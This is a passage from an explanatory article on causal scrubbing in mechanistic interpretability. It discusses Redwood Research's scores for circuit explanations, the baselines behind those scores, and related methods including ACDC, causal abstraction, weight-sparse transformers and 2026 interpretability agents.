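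This affects how to read the 35%, because part of the shortfall of an "induction" hypothesis may come from the heads' second job rather than from how they perform induction. Choosing tokens where induction helps makes that job less visible, but the heads still do it. As with versions 1 to 3, the higher score also came from allowing more paths. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe their starting hypothesis as very sparse but unable to capture most of the behaviour.

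### What a score of 86% means

The scores of 86% for the induction heads and 72% for the parenthesis checker use different baselines, so the higher score doesn't show that Redwood understood the language model better. The parenthesis checker's 0% mark is the shuffled-answer loss of 4.30, while the language model's is only 0.053 above the loss of the intact model.

A made-up case shows how much this matters. The naive induction hypothesis has a scrubbed loss of about 0.194. If the 0% mark had been 4.30 here too, the same result would have counted as

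1 − (0.194 − 0.160) / (4.30 − 0.160) ≈ 99%

and nobody would have seen a reason to refine it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn about exactly this: if a network is usually right and very confident, the baseline loss is so high that even a poor hypothesis recovers nearly everything. They suggest using the loss of a guess based on the frequency of each answer instead. For the parenthesis checker that is the constant guess with a loss of 0.57, and on that scale the combined hypothesis would score about −113% (calculated from the published losses).

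Even with a sensible baseline, it is hard to say how high a score has to be. Neel Nanda, who had worked on Anthropic's induction paper, welcomed causal scrubbing in a comment on the main post but worried that it is too strict about what counts as a real circuit, a part of the network that carries out some identifiable computation. A few months later, Buck Shlegeris commented that the biggest regret about the research was having thought these numbers were easy to interpret. A low score might mean an explanation is basically wrong, or that it is mostly right but omits many minor factors, and Shlegeris could not tell which. A result like 95% would have made it attractive to conclude that the explanation was mostly right.

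Shlegeris's comment gives the scores as "numbers like 20% and 50%", which are not the published totals. The final published versions scored 72% and 89%, but the hypothesis that scored 89% allows far more than the standard account does. The standard account, which is what most people mean by "induction", scored 35%.

Other researchers at Redwood had the same trouble. Variengien scrubbed a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, that identifies which of two people in a sentence receives something. The scrubbed model kept 22% of the original preference for the right name, with a spread of 64 percentage points either way. Variengien did not know how to interpret this either, but the best guess was that the published circuit is one of the best small sets of paths for describing the behaviour, and that many other paths, which nobody can describe briefly, also matter.

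The disagreement came up again in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a debate about the field's prospects. One participant denied that induction heads exist, in the sense of heads whose behavior induction explains well. Another replied that the heads are still evidence of structure, even if they do more than induction, because a network could have been an incomprehensible mess.

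The participants also discussed a head in GPT-2 small that lowers the probability of repeating certain earlier words. The explanation recovered 77% of the head's effect, and a more specific version recovered 30–40%. Redwood had found the same tradeoff between specificity and recovered effect in its own experiments. One participant thought even 77% was far too low. Measured against a baseline with parts of the network disabled, GPT-2 small achieves most of GPT-4's performance, so an explanation could recover a large share of that performance without explaining anything that makes GPT-4 more capable. By a rough calculation, an explanation that recovered less than 98% would miss the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and the participant proposed a threshold of about 99%.

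One participant replied that some of the missing performance may come from clumsy interventions and not from an undiscovered algorithm. Resampling can bring in odd information, and one head may normally cancel part of another's output. With the repeated words in the third induction revision, for example, the test made three heads look erratic when their outputs were regular. But the team could establish that only by finding a better description of those heads, so a low score can't be dismissed just because the intervention might have been clumsy. The other participant asked why anyone should assume the error came from the intervention when the explanation might simply be wrong. In a comment on the dialogue, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah observed that nobody reaches 99% with a meaningfully sparse explanation, even on a single behaviour.

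Shlegeris proposed that researchers use the score only to search for explanations, and judge the project by whether the explanations help with some further task, such as constructing inputs that make the model fail or telling apart two mechanisms that produce the same answer. Similarly, developers train language models to predict text but judge them largely by how well they write. The Newport example hints at how this could work, because anyone who knows that the model performs induction can predict that it will wrongly expect "Folk". Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues proposed measuring how accurate an explanation must be before it helps to find such failures, but they did not test this themselves. Nanda later took a related view, and *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how Nanda's team gave up ambitious reverse engineering for work that it can check against measurable tasks.

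## What became of the practice and the phrase

### Redwood leaves interpretability

In December 2022, Redwood Research expected causal scrubbing to be a big part of its future interpretability work and hoped to apply it to larger models. Much of its interest was in uses where a computer would manipulate a formal explanation that no human or AI had to understand. A few months later, Redwood stopped working on interpretability.

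Buck Shlegeris gave the reasons in a retrospective review. Shlegeris considered negative results the work's core contribution. Induction heads had turned out not to be the simple circuit that many people claimed, and the circuit in GPT-2 small that identifies who receives something had also scored poorly. The first such scores, in late 2022, had seemed to Shlegeris to show that the explanations were seriously incomplete. In the 2023 comment about what the numbers meant, Shlegeris was agnostic and thought it plausible that the same explanations were good enough for practical purposes. By the time of the review, Shlegeris believed that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model and that interpretability research was not going to. Redwood's own experiments covered only a few small models, which is a narrow basis for such a broad forecast.

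Shlegeris still considered the score by far the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation accounts for. But a measure of faithfulness matters less if no one can produce faithful explanations, and Shlegeris wished that Redwood had never tried.

The review also says that hardly anyone had built on the method. It suggests that researchers have little incentive to get causal scrubbing working because it is moderately annoying to implement and makes explanations look bad. Shlegeris thought the field cared little about checking whether its explanations were faithful, and he admitted that Redwood had failed to persuade many people that a low score means something important is wrong.

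The discussion under the main post supports the complaint about implementation. At first there was no public code, and one reader wrote a limited version over a weekend. Redwood Research later released its software along with training material, but one of its researchers advised people to write their own version because using Redwood's was probably more trouble than it was worth.

A reply to the review listed some exceptions. Its author had written another implementation by hand and used it to check published explanations of small networks that do modular arithmetic and compose the elements of a group. The explanation of modular arithmetic held up quite well. Two other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to two public interpretability challenges. The reply's author agreed, however, that causal scrubbing had spread slowly partly because its results keep indicating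 that explanations are not very faithful. Around May 2024, the AI Alignment Forum's tag for causal scrubbing had six posts, including four from Redwood Research's own sequence and *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*.

### Searching for circuits automatically

Causal scrubbing had more influence on methods that drop some of its requirements. Like path patching, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) addresses only which paths matter. It automates the search, starting from the network's whole graph and pruning the connections that make little difference to a chosen behaviour.

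In Redwood's terms, each connection that ACDC prunes makes the hypothesis more specific, because one more activation can be replaced. The algorithm automates one kind of refinement, with a limit on how much each step may reduce performance. It produces a list of important connections but does not explain what any part computes. A reader of Shlegeris's review asked whether its pessimism applied to such unlabelled circuits, and the reply was that Shlegeris had probably meant explanations that a person can fully understand.

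One of ACDC's authors compared it with causal scrubbing under Redwood Research's main post. ACDC, which was inspired by causal scrubbing, makes a general pass over the network to try to suggest a hypothesis, while causal scrubbing mostly tests an existing one. The author added that the division isn't strict, since the causal scrubbing sequence also shows the method being used to generate hypotheses. ACDC is slow because a network's graph contains many connections.

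### Causal abstraction

Researchers at Stanford began developing causal abstraction, a neighbouring framework, before Redwood's posts appeared. Pîslar and colleagues later measured the strength of a hypothesis within this framework. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* defines a simplified model as a causal abstraction of a network if the causal effects of the model's components summarize those of the network's components. One of Redwood's authors said that the team knew this work well, considered it different in important ways, and had forgotten to cite it.

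Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction differ partly in which swaps they allow. In the toy network, A and B check whether the first and second numbers exceed 3, and D checks whether at least one does. On the input (5, 2, 7), A is "yes", B is "no" and D is "yes". A test from causal abstraction may insert A's activation from (1, 2, 6), where A is "no". The simplified model predicts that D will change to "no", and the researcher checks whether the network's output changes accordingly. Causal scrubbing forbids this swap because A has different values on the two inputs. It allows only swaps that should leave D's answer unchanged, and it never compares the network's output with the simplified model's.

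A reader of the main post asked why causal scrubbing couldn't also make swaps that should change the network's behaviour. One of the researchers replied that the team had considered this, but such swaps may push the network into states it never normally reaches. The test might then fail even if the hypothesis correctly described how the network normally works.

Unlike causal abstraction, causal scrubbing also gives every path through the network its own copy of the input, so a part that feeds two others can supply each of them with an activation from a different input. A commenter who later co-wrote a detailed comparison of the methods first called them implementations of fundamentally the same idea, then decided that their interventions differed more than it had seemed. The commenter knew of hypotheses on which the two methods disagree but was unsure how common or serious such cases are.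 By 2025, the theory of causal abstraction had become general enough to describe causal scrubbing, path patching and several other methods in a common language. It does not, however, determine how much detail in a hypothesis justifies a five-point drop in the score.

### A standard that OpenAI's circuits do not meet

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, from OpenAI, pursues better explanations in a different way, by training networks that are easier to explain. The team forced almost all of a transformer's weights (the constants that training sets) to be zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models, so each part can interact with only a few others. For each of 20 simple Python tasks, such as closing a string with the right quotation mark, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that reached a target loss, usually 0.15. Everything outside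 the circuit stayed fixed at its average activation.

The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. The team could also make a circuit as accurate as it liked by allowing more connections. This is the same trade-off between specificity and performance, but with both measured. Counting connections provides the measure of specificity that Redwood lacked, though only for claims about which parts matter, not for claims about what those parts mean.

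One of the circuits resembles the parenthesis checker. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, an attention head averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. If this is right, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. This happens in the sparse model and in similarly capable ordinary models. An unmatched bracket in a comment before the list can also make the sparse model close a flat list twice. This explanation succeeds by the standard Shlegeris had proposed, which judges explanations by this kind of use.

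By the standards of causal scrubbing, however, the paper's own appendix describes the circuits as "not fully faithful". It divides the standard into two conditions. The first is that activations with the same claimed meaning must be interchangeable. To examine this, the team forced every node in a circuit to take one of only two values, so that all its "on" states became identical. Some tasks survived this and others did not. (Failing it need not make a node unintelligible. One node in the bracket circuit has three meaningful levels: outside a list, inside one, and inside a nested one.)

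The second condition is that any part outside the circuit must tolerate any activation that it produces on the training data. The team tested only the weaker requirement that such parts tolerate their average, and the appendix answers each of Redwood's objections to that choice:

- An average may be a value that never occurs in practice. The team replies that this matters only if the circuit depends on the supposedly irrelevant parts, and that unnatural values should do harm much more often than good.
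- The effects on the loss may be unpredictable. The team thinks this probably worsens the scores on average and is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is.
- Averages remove variation that the network may rely on. To make this less of a worry, the team also removed the circuit and left everything else intact, which severely damaged performance.

The last check shows that the circuit is necessary, but not that it would keep working if the rest of the network varied as usual. In the parenthesis checker work, version 3c scored too well when independent draws averaged out some of the noise. Freezing a part at its mean removes all of its noise, which could likewise make a circuit look better than it is. This may be one reason the team found resampling so much harder to satisfy in its early trials.

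The appendix also argues that replacing activations with averages finds more complete circuits than swapping them between paired prompts. In one task, the model has to track whether a variable is a set or a string, and both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. Swapping activations within a pair never changes the name, so it misses the part of the circuit that copies it. This is a good argument against paired prompts, but it doesn't apply to causal scrubbing with draws from the whole dataset, where the names would usually differ.

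The OpenAI team also rescaled and shifted the outputs of its pruned models before measuring the loss, because those models were often badly calibrated. Defenders of the parenthesis results had only suggested such a correction. The team said it was unclear whether this is principled in general. The corrected loss shows whether a circuit still distinguishes the right answers, but the correction can hide the errors in confidence that made Redwood's combined hypothesis look worse than a constant guess.

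*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* says that some variant of causal scrubbing will ultimately be necessary for full confidence in its circuits, though it doesn't use causal scrubbing as its main test. Even if the circuits passed such a test completely, the largest models would remain unexplained, because sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability.

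### Agents that propose and revise hypotheses

Refinement takes a lot of skilled work. Each of the induction revisions began with someone noticing an odd pattern in a head's attention. In 2026, two groups tested whether language-model agents could do this work, starting from circuits that other researchers had already found.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent they built called HyVE, for "Hypothesize, Validate, Explain". HyVE takes one part of a circuit at a time, examines its activations, proposes a role for it in plain language and writes code to test the hypothesis. If the result counts against the hypothesis, the agent tries another, up to a total of three. The test circuits came from 84 small transformers that earlier researchers had trained to follow known programs, so HyVE's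 explanations could be compared with the correct role of each of the 163 parts.

One of these transformers outputs the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". HyVE found that the output of the first MLP differed in size between "x" and other tokens, and proposed that this MLP detects "x". It planned to swap the MLP's activations between the two kinds of token and check whether the final answer changed as if the token itself had changed. This test is in the style of causal abstraction, since the swap is supposed to change the model's behaviour.

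The team ran HyVE with four language models. Two of them, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also graded every model's descriptions and account of the overall task. The team kept the lower of the two grades, partly to limit any bias towards a grader's own answers. People rated the planned tests on a sample of 17 parts.

| Model | Correct role category | Description score (0–1) | Task identified | Code runs without error | Soundness of planned tests (0–2) |
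|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% | 1.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% | 1.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% | 1.41 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% | 0.71 |

The three stronger models almost always proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations, but they had more trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed. One weak plan was meant to test whether a part detects spam by combining information from earlier tokens, but it never examined the combining. Removing the testing stage lowered the share of tasks identified by 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model.

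Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a ten-part circuit that Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, uses to add three numbers. Claude described eight parts correctly, and GPT-5.4 described six. Gemini, which had identified the most tasks in the small transformers, got one right and seven wrong, often because it mistook a signal that correlated with the answer for a cause of it.

HyVE uses neither causal scrubbing nor loss recovered. It gives each hypothesis a yes-or-no verdict and moves on after the first "yes", so the process provides no reason to make a successful hypothesis more specific. It also tests the parts of a hypothesis separately, which is risky because the three claims in Redwood's naive induction hypothesis did much better separately than together. Causal scrubbing would also help with the weak plans, since it derives the swaps from the hypothesis and so cannot leave out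 a claim that the hypothesis states formally. A person or an agent would first have to turn HyVE's plain-language descriptions into graphs.

### Grading the agents

HyVE's small transformers have known correct explanations, which natural networks lack. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) compared their agent's explanations with published ones instead. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, worked through six circuits from the literature. In each round it read the latest results, listed three to five hypotheses and chose further experiments. It averaged 4.5 rounds per part. Its explanations matched the published ones fairly well, but so did those of a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and answered in one pass.

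The team then found reasons to distrust the comparison. Claude could list the heads in the GPT-2 small circuit for identifying a recipient, with their roles, without running any experiment, so it had evidently learned the published answer in training. It also relied on the experimental results, because its performance fell sharply when the team replaced more than about 70% of the signal with scrambled results. Smaller amounts of noise made little difference, which could mean either that Claude was remembering the answer or that it could still make out the pattern. Khan and colleagues left this task out of their benchmark because of these doubts.

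The published explanations can also be wrong or incomplete. One paper had labelled a head in the small model Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, but when Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. Redwood had the same problem with the previous-token head in its induction experiment. The recipient circuit, one of the six answer keys, did badly when Variengien scrubbed it, so an agent that reproduced the published account perfectly would have repeated its omissions.

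As a partial remedy, Haklay and colleagues suggest a measure that needs no published explanation. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the network's output. They used this to score an agent's grouping of heads, with higher values meaning tighter groups. The experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, random ones between −0.28 and −0.18, and the agent's averaged close to zero. Like causal scrubbing, the measure relies on swaps that should do no harm, but it exchanges weights between heads rather than activations between inputs. It can support the claim that two heads belong together, but it does not show that the agent has described their job correctly. This evaluation does not use causal scrubbing or loss recovered either.

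### The phrase

"Hypothesis refinement" does not seem to have become a technical term in interpretability. Haklay and colleagues write that their agent "refines hypotheses", in the ordinary scientific sense of revising an idea in light of new results. The phrase has the same broad sense in other fields, as in Qiu and colleagues' work on inductive reasoning, where a language model proposes a rule to fit some examples and revises the rule when it gets some of them wrong.

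That kind of refinement starts when a hypothesis fails. Redwood's researchers did this too when they corrected the parenthesis checker's depth test, but they also added detail to hypotheses that were already doing well, to see how much of the score would remain. HyVE stops revising a hypothesis once it does well.
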